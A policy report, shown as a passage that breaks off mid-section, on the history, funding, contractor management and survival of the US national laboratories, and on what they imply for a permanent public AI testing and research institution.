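# What the US national laboratories suggest for permanent public AI research institutions

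## The national laboratories and the public AI institutions now proposed

The US Department of Energy (DOE) sponsors 17 national laboratories. They look after the country's nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and supercomputers, and study subjects from batteries to the atmosphere. Several grew out of the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Universities, companies and nonprofit organizations run all but one for the government, on government sites.

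Some policy groups now want a permanent public body of this kind for artificial intelligence (AI). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* urges the Commerce Department to sponsor a privately run AI laboratory, and cites the record of existing centers as evidence that this arrangement works. The strength of that evidence depends on what made the existing centers work and how many of those conditions an AI laboratory would share.

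### Where the laboratories came from

AIP's *DOE National Laboratories* describes how several DOE offices divide oversight of the laboratories. The Office of Science, which conducts most of the department's basic research, oversees ten of the 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, oversees the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The laboratories vary widely in size. Sandia spent $4.6 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2025 and Ames spent $48 million, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*.

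Before the Second World War the federal government paid for very little science outside agriculture, but it began funding much more during the war. *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) describes how the Manhattan Engineer District, which developed the atomic bomb, set up research centers by contract. The University of California managed Los Alamos, the University of Chicago ran what became Argonne, and DuPont operated the Hanford site in Washington State. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency and a predecessor of DOE, took over all of these sites.

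The commission had the legal power to turn these places into ordinary government laboratories but chose not to. According to Dale and Moy, a principal reason was that most of the scientists clearly did not want to join the military or the civil service. They preferred university and industrial employers, who gave them more freedom and better salaries. So the commission kept the wartime contracts going but changed some of the operators. Chicago thought peacetime production of nuclear materials was incompatible with a university's work and asked to give it up, and the Monsanto Chemical Company took over the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. For Sandia, which had to turn weapon designs into something factories could make, the commissioners persuaded the telephone company AT&T to take the contract, because it had both a research laboratory and a manufacturing arm.

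### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

This arrangement is called government-owned, contractor-operated. The federal government owns the site and equipment, and the contractor employs the staff. A physicist at Los Alamos, for example, works for a company named Triad National Security, not the federal government. DOE sets the laboratory's missions, covers its costs and pays the contractor a fee. It also keeps a field office of its own employees at each site to oversee the work. In theory, the department decides what it wants done and the laboratory decides how to do it. Much of the later argument about the laboratories concerns who decides what in practice.

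Because the operator is separate from the laboratory, the department can replace the operator and keep the laboratory. The University of California managed Los Alamos until 2006, a second contractor managed it until 2018, and Triad has managed it since (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*, 2026). The only laboratory without an outside operator is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the National Laboratory Directors' Council (NLDC, 2021) lists as both owned and operated by the government.

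Argonne, in the Chicago suburbs, is a fair example of a national laboratory's year. Argonne National Laboratory's *Advancing U.S. Energy Leadership* reports $1.2 billion of spending and 3,800 employees, 1,500 of them scientists and engineers, for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025). Laurin-Kovitz (2026), in *Welcome to Argonne National Laboratory*, gives slightly higher figures for the same year, $1.3 billion and more than 3,880 people. Another 8,000 researchers came from outside to use the laboratory's machines, which include an X-ray source and Aurora, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

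Nearly all of Argonne's research money was federal. DOE supplied $1,124 million, or 93 percent, of the $1,214 million in federal research money that Argonne spent. The Defense Department was second with $26 million.

In July 2025, ninety minutes of heavy rain sent water into more than 25 of Argonne's facilities. One accelerator stayed shut all year after a radioactive contamination event in 2024. Around the end of the fiscal year, the laboratory offered its staff buyouts. WTTW News' *Staff Shakeup at Fermilab and Argonne as Buyouts Follow Budgeted Funding Drop* linked them to changed research priorities at the Department of Energy (DOE) and to a proposed budget that cut the Office of Science by about 14 percent for fiscal 2026. Congress did not apply the proposed cut to Argonne. DOE's *Funding by Site Detail* shows the laboratory's Office of Science funding rising from $652.6 million in 2025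 to $693.2 million in 2026. Other DOE offices also fund Argonne and may have cut their share, but on these figures the laboratory was preparing to shrink before anyone knew whether it would have to. The administration has requested $594.8 million for 2027, a cut of 14 percent.

The Office of Science grades each of its ten contractors every year, and the Department of Energy uses the grades to set the contractor's fee and to help decide whether to extend the contract or open it to competitors. The Department of Energy's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* covers eight goals. Argonne got an A for the quality and productivity of its research, and a B+, the lowest passing grade, both for the contractor's leadership and for environment, safety and health. WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026) reported that the contractor, a company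 owned by the University of Chicago, earned $6 million, which was 94 percent of its available fee.

That is half a percent of what the laboratory spends. Keeping the contract is probably worth more to the university than the fee. In July 2026 the department renewed it for five years from October 1, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. The university or its company has run Argonne since the laboratory began.

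### FFRDCs and civil-service agencies

Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal category for privately run bodies with a long-term tie to one sponsoring agency. An FFRDC exists to meet a research need that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The 41 FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. They include NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and three units of the RAND Corporation that advise the military.

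Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, identifies access to data and duration as the two defining features of an FFRDC's relationship with its sponsoring agency. An FFRDC may see government data and companies' proprietary data that a normal contractor would never see. In exchange, it must work in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and not use what it has learned to compete with private firms. Its contract lasts up to five years, and after a review the agency may renew it for up to five more, as often as it likes. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

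An agency that wants to sponsor such a center has to show that no existing source would meet its need and that it has enough expertise to judge the center's work. A department with no AI specialists could not properly sponsor an AI laboratory, because nobody on the government's side could tell good work from bad.

Unlike an FFRDC, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, employs civil servants, and federal rules govern how it hires them and what it can pay. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs joining AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. An FFRDC is exempt from many federal hiring and pay rules, but its sponsor still has to find the money for higher salaries. In the 1960s the House Appropriations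 Committee found that contracts with nonprofit operators were often, in words that Dale and Moy quote, "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales."

An agency can do its own research and also sponsor a center that an outside organization operates. Since 2014, NIST has sponsored a small federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for cybersecurity, operated by the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. The center received about $30 million of federal money in fiscal 2025. Setting it up took 17 months from the first public notice to the contract.

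### Three jobs for a public AI institution

Proposals for a public AI institution tend to conflate three jobs that need quite different resources. All three concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

- **Testing other people's models.** A body that tests AI models for capabilities, faults and dangers is an evaluator. It needs access to models that companies have already trained, people skilled at probing them, and, by the Federation's estimate, millions of dollars of computing a year.
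- **Research on measurement and safety.** Working out why models behave as they do, and how to predict it, takes experienced researchers with freedom to choose problems and publish, plus enough computing to train small models for experiments.
- **Building models.** The Federation puts the cost of creating one industry-scale model from scratch at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, before anyone has paid for its successor.

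Of these jobs, research fits the FFRDC rules best, because the category exists for research. Testing fits less well. The government memorandum that set the criteria in 1967 excluded organizations engaged mainly in routine quality control and testing, according to the notes to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*. The present regulation drops that wording but still requires a research or development need. Inventing tests for new kinds of model would surely meet that requirement, but running the same tests on every release might not. Building models raises a separate problem if the same center also does testing, because examining companies' unreleased models while offering a rival model would conflict with the ban on using privileged access to compete.

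Two governments already have institutions that evaluate AI. The US one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, and hires under federal rules. It was founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025.

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also began as an AI Safety Institute. It is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it both tests models and does research on AI safety.

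The national laboratories also do some of this work. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists adversarial testing of AI models, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The laboratories could therefore host a public AI program as well as serve as an example for one.

### What carries over from one institution to another

A lesson from one institution applies to another when the cause of the result in the first is also present in the second. Other similarities matter little. If the lesson is about who employs the staff, it hardly matters that Argonne has accelerators and an AI evaluator would not. Such a lesson depends on whether the contractor can offer what scientists want. In 1947 the contractors could, because they were the universities and industrial firms where scientists preferred to work. An AI laboratory under a university contract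 would be exempt from the civil-service pay cap, but it would still compete for staff with companies that pay several times that cap.

Independence from industry is a harder case, and the weapons laboratories may be the wrong precedent for it. Dale and Moy note that the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors avoided the conflict-of-interest complaints then surfacing at the Defense Department because the law prohibited a commercial nuclear weapons industry. AT&T, for example, could not be accused of using Sandia to sell weapons. The Air Force had no such protection. From 1954 it relied on an engineering firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, for technical direction of its missile program, through a subsidiary that the firm kept separate from its commercial business. In 1958 the firm merged into a larger company, TRW, which planned to keep directing the work while bidding for defense production contracts.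 Competitors objected, and in 1960 a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, took over the job.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that private firms have driven frontier AI, whereas the government led the development of nuclear weapons. If that difference is what matters, the missile program is a better guide than Los Alamos to choosing an operator for an AI evaluator.

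Another difficulty is that people who cite the national laboratories are citing institutions that lasted. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* (2024) treats contractor operation as an important reason for the laboratories' "sustained vitality", and it may be one. But although most of the survivors had contractors, so did the centers that disappeared, and an estimate of how likely a contractor-run center is to survive has to count both.

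There were a good many. Dale and Moy count 23 centers in 1951, 74 in 1969 and 39 in 1976. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) puts the low point at 34, in 1982. The Defense Department went from 39 centers in the early 1960s to eight in 1976, while the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories came through with what Dale and Moy call no major losses. (Dale worked at Sandia, one of the survivors.)

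These totals overstate how many centers closed. The *Annotated List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* names the centers that lost the status, and 32 of them were education laboratories and research centers under the federal Office of Education that left the list in 1969 and 1972. A center could also lose the status without closing, as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University did. It left the list in 1978 and still operates.

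Some atomic centers did not last, however. Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania's proton accelerator lost its status as an atomic center in 1971, and Harvard and MIT's Cambridge Electron Accelerator closed in 1974. Each was built around a single machine, while Argonne and Oak Ridge had many lines of work to fall back on. Two cases are weak evidence, but an AI evaluator with one task and one sponsor would resemble the accelerators more than Argonne or Oak Ridge.

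## The historical record: how the laboratories kept their funding and purpose

Most of the national laboratories have outlived their original work. In *Preservation of the Laboratory Is Not a Mission*, Hallonsten and Heinze (2016) asked why none of the ten Office of Science laboratories had ever closed. Nine of the ten existed by 1967. Spending on the laboratories fell in real terms in the 1970s, rose steeply in the 1980s, fell again in the 1990s and recovered in the 2000s. The government kept all nine open throughout and founded the tenth.

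The ten are survivors by definition, but five of them date from 1947 or earlier and have come through every round of cuts since.

Most of the big laboratories have also grown. The table compares the fiscal 1998 budgets of nine of them, from Issues in Science and Technology's *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, with their fiscal 2025 costs, from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). Consumer prices nearly doubled in between, so the second column of figures adjusts for inflation.

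| Laboratory | 1998 budget ($ million) | 1998 budget in 2025 dollars | 2025 costs ($ million) | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 1,307 | 2,570 | 4,843 | +88% |
| Los Alamos | 1,146 | 2,260 | 4,101 | +82% |
| Lawrence Livermore | 1,080 | 2,130 | 2,986 | +40% |
| Oak Ridge | 605 | 1,190 | 2,127 | +78% |
| Idaho | 715 | 1,410 | 1,967 | +40% |
| Pacific Northwest | 494 | 970 | 1,583 | +63% |
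| Lawrence Berkeley | 268 | 530 | 1,208 | +129% |
| Argonne | 579 | 1,140 | 1,206 | +6% |
| Brookhaven | 480 | 950 | 729 | −23% |

The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable because the 2025 costs leave out large construction projects, but the nine laboratories' combined funding still grew by more than half. Most of the new money went to the three weapons laboratories, which had lost nuclear testing by 1998. Brookhaven stayed open despite losing almost a quarter of its budget.

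### Machines that outside scientists need

SLAC, a laboratory near Stanford University, was founded in the early 1960s to study particle physics with one machine, a long straight accelerator. In principle it could have closed once physicists had learned what they could from that machine.

In 1970 SLAC began building a ring called SPEAR, in which particles circulated and collided. Electrons travelling in a circle give off X-rays, which researchers in other fields could use to study the structure of materials and molecules. Outside groups set up instruments on the ring and worked alongside the particle physicists. By the early 1990s the X-ray users had taken over SPEAR completely. SLAC later turned a third of the original accelerator into an X-ray laser, which opened in 2009, a year after the last particle collider there shut down.

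Hallonsten and Heinze call the first step layering, in which a laboratory adds new work on top of the old, and the second conversion, in which it puts existing equipment to a new use. Neither step required anyone to decide at the outset that SLAC should change its purpose.

Other laboratories made the same shift. Brookhaven's X-ray source started up in 1982, and *The New Big Science*, in Physics Today, says that materials-science machines began to replace particle accelerators as the leading projects at the largest laboratories around that time. Westfall (2012), in *Institutional persistence and the material transformation of the US national labs*, traces a change in the arguments for funding to Argonne's X-ray source in the 1990s. Promoters had justified earlier machines by appealing to national security and the cultural value of science in a free society, but they justified the new ones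 by their practical uses.

A machine like this gives a laboratory supporters elsewhere. If it closes, chemists and biologists at many universities lose their experiments, and they can complain to many members of Congress. The Institute for Progress' *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) attributes the resilience of the Office of Science's budget under both parties to these facilities and to the spread of laboratories across Republican and Democratic states. The two explanations are hard to separate, because every machine has users and is also in some member's district. Congress could have been responding to either when it declined to apply the proposed 2026 cut to Argonne.

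Germany offers a partial check on how much US district politics explains the laboratories' survival. DESY, a particle physics laboratory in Hamburg, went through almost the same sequence as SLAC, and X-ray users gradually took over its collision ring too. None of Germany's comparable laboratories closed either, which suggests that the machines and their users explain a good deal on their own.

### Oak Ridge and Weinberg's case for redeployment

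Oak Ridge nearly lost its purpose in 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission made Argonne the country's only center for reactor development. The physicist I. I. Rabi, one of the commission's scientific advisers, tried to persuade the Oak Ridge scientists to move together to the new laboratory at Brookhaven. Alvin Weinberg, who took over Oak Ridge's physics division that year, went to see Argonne's director. They agreed that Oak Ridge would concentrate on exotic research reactors and leave power reactors to Argonne, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Weinberg saves ORNL*.

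Weinberg became director of Oak Ridge in 1955. By 1961 the laboratory had lost three large reactor projects in 14 years, and its managers had learned not to depend on a few big machines. Congressional committees were also pressing the commission to broaden its laboratories' work. Weinberg organized a seminar on what Oak Ridge should do next and told the staff to look for long-term problems big enough to need a laboratory of its size. He expected most of these problems to lie outside nuclear energy.

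Desalination looked like a good fit for Oak Ridge, which had excellent chemists who understood solutions from their work on reactor fuel. The Interior Department's desalination office was reluctant to pay for the work, but the interior secretary and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission pushed the arrangement through. By 1965, 100 researchers were working on it. The most ambitious plan was to build large reactors on desert coasts to supply electricity and fresh water for farming. Reactor costs then rose sharply, the plan had been dropped by 1968, and nobody built one of these complexes.

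Biology went better. Engineers at Oak Ridge had designed fast centrifuges to enrich uranium, and a biology team adapted them to separate viruses from impurities. By the late 1960s, commercial versions were purifying vaccine for millions of people. The National Institutes of Health and the National Cancer Institute paid for much of the biology research. The biology division became the laboratory's largest, with 450 people.

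In his foreword to Johnson and Schaffer's fiftieth-anniversary history of Oak Ridge, Weinberg noted that the Atomic Energy Commission had called its sites "national" laboratories in 1947 when it could have called them atomic energy laboratories. An atomic energy laboratory loses its purpose once the problems of atomic energy are solved or people stop caring about them, but a national laboratory can take up any problem of national importance. This, Weinberg wrote, leaves it "more or less ensured immortality by virtue of its name." He admitted that survival had worried Oak Ridge from the beginning, as he thought it worried every organization, and he thought the fair question was whether the laboratory had also done "great things."

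This argument comes from a former director, in a book that the laboratory commissioned. A name does not provide money for salaries. The argument also assumes that people assembled for one problem will be good at another. That was partly true at Oak Ridge, where the chemists did useful work on desalination but could not make reactors cheap.

Before 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission supplied all of Oak Ridge's funds. A decade later other agencies supplied about 14 percent of a budget of $100 million, or roughly $790 million in 2025 dollars. In fiscal 2025 sponsors outside the Department of Energy supplied 17 percent of a budget nearly three times as large in real terms. Oak Ridge's work changed far more than its sponsorship, and its main fields now include supercomputing, neutron science and advanced manufacturing. This was possible because its sponsor's responsibilities also grew when Congress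 replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s with an agency responsible for all kinds of energy.

Some laboratories depend much more on other agencies. Outside sponsors pay for 30 percent of the work at Idaho and 29 percent at Sandia. At Fermilab and the Jefferson laboratory, which specialize in particle or nuclear physics, the share is about 2 percent. Both are still open, so a laboratory can evidently survive with a single sponsor, at least if that sponsor is as large and committed as the Department of Energy.

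### The weapons laboratories after nuclear testing

In 1992 the weapons laboratories had a worse problem than Oak Ridge ever did. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States had stopped making new warheads, and Congress had imposed a nine-month halt on nuclear tests. The American Prospect (1992) described three options under debate in Washington. The laboratories could stick to defense, they could work on civilian technology that would also help defense, or the government could turn at least one of them, presumably Livermore, into a civilian research center.

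President Clinton extended the testing halt in July 1993 and asked for another way to be sure that the weapons worked. Victor Reis, who ran defense programs at the Department of Energy, led a small group with two people from each weapons laboratory. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the group's proposal to replace test explosions with a detailed physical understanding of each stage of a warhead.

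In a thermonuclear weapon, chemical explosives first squeeze a core of plutonium. The core starts a nuclear chain reaction and gives off X-rays, and the X-rays set off a second, larger stage. Under stockpile stewardship, as the program became known, scientists study these steps separately:

- At Los Alamos they take X-ray pictures of implosions that use a harmless substitute for plutonium.
- In Nevada they use real plutonium, but too little to sustain a chain reaction.
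- At Livermore they fire lasers at tiny capsules of fuel to reproduce some of the conditions inside an exploding weapon.

Scientists then combine the pieces in a computer simulation of the whole explosion. They also take old warheads apart to see how they are aging.

The laboratories bought the supercomputers for that last stage of simulation. Without tests, a model was the only way to see the complete explosion, and the materials in the weapons were aging. The designers who had worked on real tests were also close to retirement, and the planners wanted models ready while those designers could still judge them. The planners estimated that they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best machine of 1993. At the usual pace, doubling every 18 months, computers would have become only about 100 times faster. So the laboratories worked with computer companies on machines that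 split a problem among thousands of processors, which was then a new and risky approach. They took turns buying each larger machine, and they met the target.

The program also estimated how long the plutonium cores of warheads would last. Some experts had feared that the plutonium would swell and weaken with age, which could have forced the government to build an expensive new factory for cores. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore reported that most types of core should last at least 85 years.

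Reis's group expected the new approach to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years (about $9 billion to $11 billion a year in 2025 dollars), roughly what the testing program had cost. Each laboratory got a major new facility and its own supercomputer.

Congress put the stockpile stewardship program into law in November 1993. David Packard, the electronics entrepreneur who led a review of the laboratories under President Reagan, had warned their directors that "Preservation of the laboratory is not a mission," but the 1993 law came close to making it one. According to the amendment notes in the United States Code's *Stockpile stewardship program* (2021), the program's only stated purpose at first was to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. Congress added the aim of keeping the weapons safe and reliable without testing only in 2009.

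The law set aside only $157 million for the first year. A political bargain probably did more to protect the program. When Clinton sent the treaty banning nuclear tests to the Senate, he made American acceptance conditional on stewardship. This gave both opponents of testing and supporters of a strong arsenal a reason to support the weapons laboratories. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because it doubted that stewardship would work, but the program continued. The yearly assessments that laboratory directors must sign also create a permanent need for the program's work.

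### Money the laboratories can spend themselves

Each laboratory funds laboratory-directed research by adding a small charge to nearly everything its sponsors pay for. Its researchers compete for the money, and the director picks the winners. The Department of Energy checks each project before it starts, but the ideas come from the laboratory. Some version of this program has existed since the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep its best scientists and let them respond quickly to new discoveries.

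Congress has argued about the size of the fund for decades. The general cap was 8 percent of a laboratory's funds until 2014, when Congress cut it to 6 percent. Since 2015, the United States Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* has set a minimum as well as a cap for the weapons laboratories, which must get between 5 and 7 percent of their national security money for the fund.

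In fiscal 2025 the 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 laboratory-directed research and development projects, an average of $380,000 each. The total was $734 million in fiscal 2021, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports*, so it grew about 14 percent after inflation. The three weapons laboratories spent two-thirds of the 2025 total. Fermilab spent less than 1 percent of its budget on these projects.

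The usual example of success is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. In 2008 Lawrence Berkeley gave one of these grants to a team, co-led by Jennifer Doudna, that was studying a bacterial immune system. Doudna published the key paper four years later and shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Institute for Progress also cites laboratories in which robots and AI systems run experiments. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley paid for early versions from their own funds, years before federal agencies set up programs for them.

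The robot laboratories are the more useful example here because they show directors starting a line of work that the government later decided to fund. CRISPR was a great discovery, but it did not give Berkeley a new purpose, and a few spectacular results are to be expected from more than 2,000 projects a year. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY24 LDRD Annual Report Overview* traces more than half of that year's patents to a fund that takes 5 to 6 percent of the budget. That comparison overstates the fund's relative productivity, since much of the laboratory's other work is secret and was unlikely to produce public patents.

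### The Superconducting Super Collider

In October 1993, a month before the stewardship law, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the largest basic science project ever attempted. It was to be an 87-kilometer underground ring in Texas for smashing protons together. The government had spent about $2 billion on it, more than $4 billion in today's money.

The project seemed to have many of the features that protected the existing laboratories. The machine would have been unique, two presidents had backed it, and it was expected to create more than 2,000 technical jobs. In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 for construction.

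*A bridge too far* (Riordan 2016) argues that the Superconducting Super Collider was too large for one country to pay for. It also blames the decision to build a new laboratory from scratch in Texas. Riordan and his coauthors put the extra cost of the new site at about $2 billion. Fermilab, near Chicago, already had experienced accelerator builders, who could have worked on other things whenever Congress provided less than the project needed. In Texas there was nothing else to work on, and funding shortfalls delayed the collider, which made it more expensive. Many senior physicists did not want to move there, so managers hired engineers from military contractors, who clashed with the physicists over how to run the project. By the time the project had a proper system for tracking costs, in 1992, many in Congress had already decided it was out of control.

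Local jobs did not save the Superconducting Super Collider, and they may have hurt it. Texas wanted the jobs so openly that opponents could present the collider as a favor to one state.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had similar troubles but finished its Large Hadron Collider, even though the cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs to more than 4.3 billion. CERN put the collider in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier machine, and more than 20 countries contributed. Its managers answered to a council of member states and did not face a yearly vote on whether to continue. Riordan thinks a smaller American collider at Fermilab would probably have survived too. Nobody can test that, but CERN's experience makes it plausible.

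A half-built machine has no users yet, and this one had no older programs to keep its staff employed through a bad year. The mechanisms that protect a laboratory seem to work much better once it is running.

### Adaptation or self-preservation

Mission drift, the movement of an institution away from its founding purpose, can be seen as a sensible way to keep using skilled teams and rare equipment that the country has already paid for, since it would be wasteful to scatter them once the first problem is solved. It can also be seen as self-preservation, in which the laboratory looks for a new problem to justify its budget.

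The laboratories' new programs can often be explained either as a search for funding or as a good use of their abilities. In 2023 a $1.8 billion program to build a new generation of supercomputers was ending, and an advisory committee reported "much anxiety" among the staff about what would follow. That summer, as Taylor (2023) reported in *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*, laboratory staff published a 200-page plan for AI research, designed partly as a follow-on to the supercomputer program and possibly several times as large. The timing could suggest that they wanted to replace the money they were losing, but the laboratories did have the computers and the people who knew how to run them. Rick Stevens of Argonne, one of the plan's organizers, also told a Senate briefing that the department was probably the wrong body to lead on monitoring and regulating AI, which suggests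 that growth was not the only aim.

A laboratory's motives are hard to prove, but one sign of them is whether it ever ends programs. An organization that mainly wants to survive will add new programs and keep the old ones. SLAC closed its particle colliders, and Oak Ridge dropped its desalination work. But Hallonsten and Heinze also found laboratories that added programs largely to preserve the status quo, and SLAC's change may owe something to luck. A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on the New Big Science* argues that particle physics left the laboratories because the Super Collider's cancellation wrecked the field.

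Another sign is whether people who could go elsewhere want what the laboratory offers. The National Institutes of Health chose to fund biology at Oak Ridge when it could have spent the money at universities, whereas the Interior Department's desalination office had to be pressured into funding work there.

Stewardship is the hardest case because the government did need a substitute for testing, and the work on plutonium was valuable. But the laboratories helped design the program that saved them, and its cost matched the budget they were about to lose. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* reports that Reis wanted a program that "truly challenged the labs," so keeping the scientists busy was part of the plan from the start. Reis and his colleagues are open about this, and they regard the scientists' skill as part of what deters an enemy.

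Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, think a much smaller program would be enough. They cite a National Academy of Sciences finding that the reliability of existing weapons depends entirely on their non-nuclear parts. They also note that the 1994 strategy included the assurance that "No new weapons are being designed," but that since 2018 the program has put growing emphasis on new designs. Its research funding was $2 billion in 2019, and the request for 2026 was $4.2 billion, an increase of about two-thirds after inflation. Both authors want fewer nuclear weapons, and Reis and colleagues worked for the department that maintains them, so both accounts may be biased. But the program has drifted from looking after old weapons to also helping design new ones, whether or not the newer purpose is a good one.

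The laboratories' survival is consistent with both readings. Comparing the cost and quality of their work with the same work at a university or a company would settle more of these arguments. It would also help to know more about laboratories that failed to adapt, as Hallonsten and Heinze acknowledge.

### Which of these an AI institution could have

A new AI body would find the laboratories' reliance on their machines hardest to copy, because computers age much faster than accelerators. Part of an accelerator that SLAC built in the 1960s went into a leading instrument that opened in 2009. The stewardship program's ten-year goal was a computer that could do 100 trillion calculations a second. By 2016 Livermore had one 170 times faster than that goal, and the one that Oak Ridge installed in 2022 was about 60 times faster than Livermore's. An AI body that relied on its computers to make it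 indispensable would have to ask Congress for new ones every few years. The weapons laboratories have managed this for three decades, but they could point to a legal duty that they could not perform without the machines.

A public AI institution might own other things that nobody else has. If it tests models, it could build up years of results on systems that are no longer available, or hold secret information about weapons that a company could not use in its own tests. Berkeley Lab's director, Mike Witherell, attributes the laboratories' leading role in the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science, to their computing power, scientific data and experimental facilities. An evaluator would probably have only the data. If it also built up computing power and lent it to university researchers, it would gain the kind of outside users who defend X-ray sources, although those researchers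 could leave as soon as someone offered them newer chips.

A mission set in law is much easier to arrange. The stewardship example suggests that the wording matters less than whether somebody in government regularly needs the result. Legislators could easily pass a law telling an AI center to preserve national expertise, and then underfund the center. If the law instead barred an official from approving some important use of AI without the center's assessment, the government would need the center's work every year.

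A small AI center could also have several sponsors, since defense, health and homeland security agencies all have reasons to want AI systems tested. These sponsors could keep the center alive if its home department lost interest. Local employment would not help much, because the center would employ only a few hundred specialists in one city, far fewer than Los Alamos does.

An AI center could also have its own research fund, and would need one because the field changes so quickly. But if its budget were the $30 million that NIST's cybersecurity center received, six percent would be $1.8 million, enough for fewer than five projects at the national laboratories' average cost. With so few projects a year, a director could not risk many failures.

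## Commissions and audits: contractor management and federal oversight

The national laboratories have lasted even though outside reviewers have repeatedly found fault with how the government runs them. Congress and the Department of Energy have repeatedly commissioned outside reviews, and by 2015 panels and commissions had studied the laboratories more than 50 times in four decades. Three of the largest studies, in 1995, 2014 and 2015, found that the department interferes too much in how its contractors work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has warned since 1990 that the department does not control its contractors well enough. Both criticisms can be true, because a department can check every travel request and still lose control of a billion-dollar construction project.

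### The "what" and the "how"

The 2015 study came from the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, which Congress ordered in a 2014 spending law. Congress wanted to know whether the 17 laboratories' work matched the Department of Energy's priorities, whether they duplicated one another, what they cost and how the department's supervision affected them. The nine commissioners visited all 17, interviewed staff at more than 100 offices and heard 85 witnesses. The department published their unanimous report in October 2015.

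The commission judged the government and the laboratories by the agreement behind contractor operation, in which the government decides "what" to do and the laboratory decides "how." For example, the government decided that the W76 warhead, built to last 20 years, should last 60. The weapons laboratories had to work out which parts were aging and how to deal with them without a nuclear test. Officials need to know enough to set a sensible goal, but the scientists can use methods no official would have thought of.

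The commission found that both sides had broken this bargain. Laboratories hid some of their contacts with Congress and other agencies, told the department about problems late, and quietly started programs in new fields to get ahead of their rivals. The department stopped trusting what the laboratories told it, so it added milestones and rules and divided funding into smaller amounts. When a few contractors managed badly, it tightened the rules for all contractors.

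A task force led by Robert Galvin of the electronics company Motorola had already made these complaints in 1995, when it proposed new futures for ten of the laboratories. Its 23 members worked for ten months, according to AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995), and most had no long connection with the department. They concluded in the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995) that "Government ownership and operation of these laboratories does not work well." They thought the contractors ran the laboratories in name only.

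Some of the larger laboratories had to follow about 30,000 requirements, and a laboratory could expect 200 to 400 oversight reviews a year. At least 12 layers of management stood between the assistant secretary for defense programs and a bench scientist. One laboratory that wanted to outsource its cafeteria had to write a complete workforce restructuring plan for the 22 workers there. After one contractor's employee had a car accident, the department required defensive driving lessons for everyone who drove on laboratory business.

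Galvin's group thought this growth was natural because officials who want to be useful add supervision, which requires more officials, who then add more supervision. Congress contributes by making the department answer for details. The driving lessons suggest another cause. A new rule lets an official show that the department responded to an accident, but thousands of people each lose a few hours complying with it.

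The money also became fragmented. In fiscal 2014 Congress paid for nuclear weapons work through one appropriation divided among 70 programs and projects. The department split these into 321 budget codes, and the money reached the sites in 1,278 separate pots, or 2,369 counting money from earlier years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, could move up to $5 million or 10 percent, whichever was less, between the larger categories. Larger transfers needed permission from Congress, which took three to six months.

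### How a scientist got permission to attend a conference

Before 2012, a scientist at a weapons laboratory who wanted to go to a conference needed three people inside the laboratory to agree. An analyst checked that there was money, a line manager judged whether the trip was worthwhile, and an associate director decided. A Los Alamos official quoted in GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2015) said this usually took a matter of weeks.

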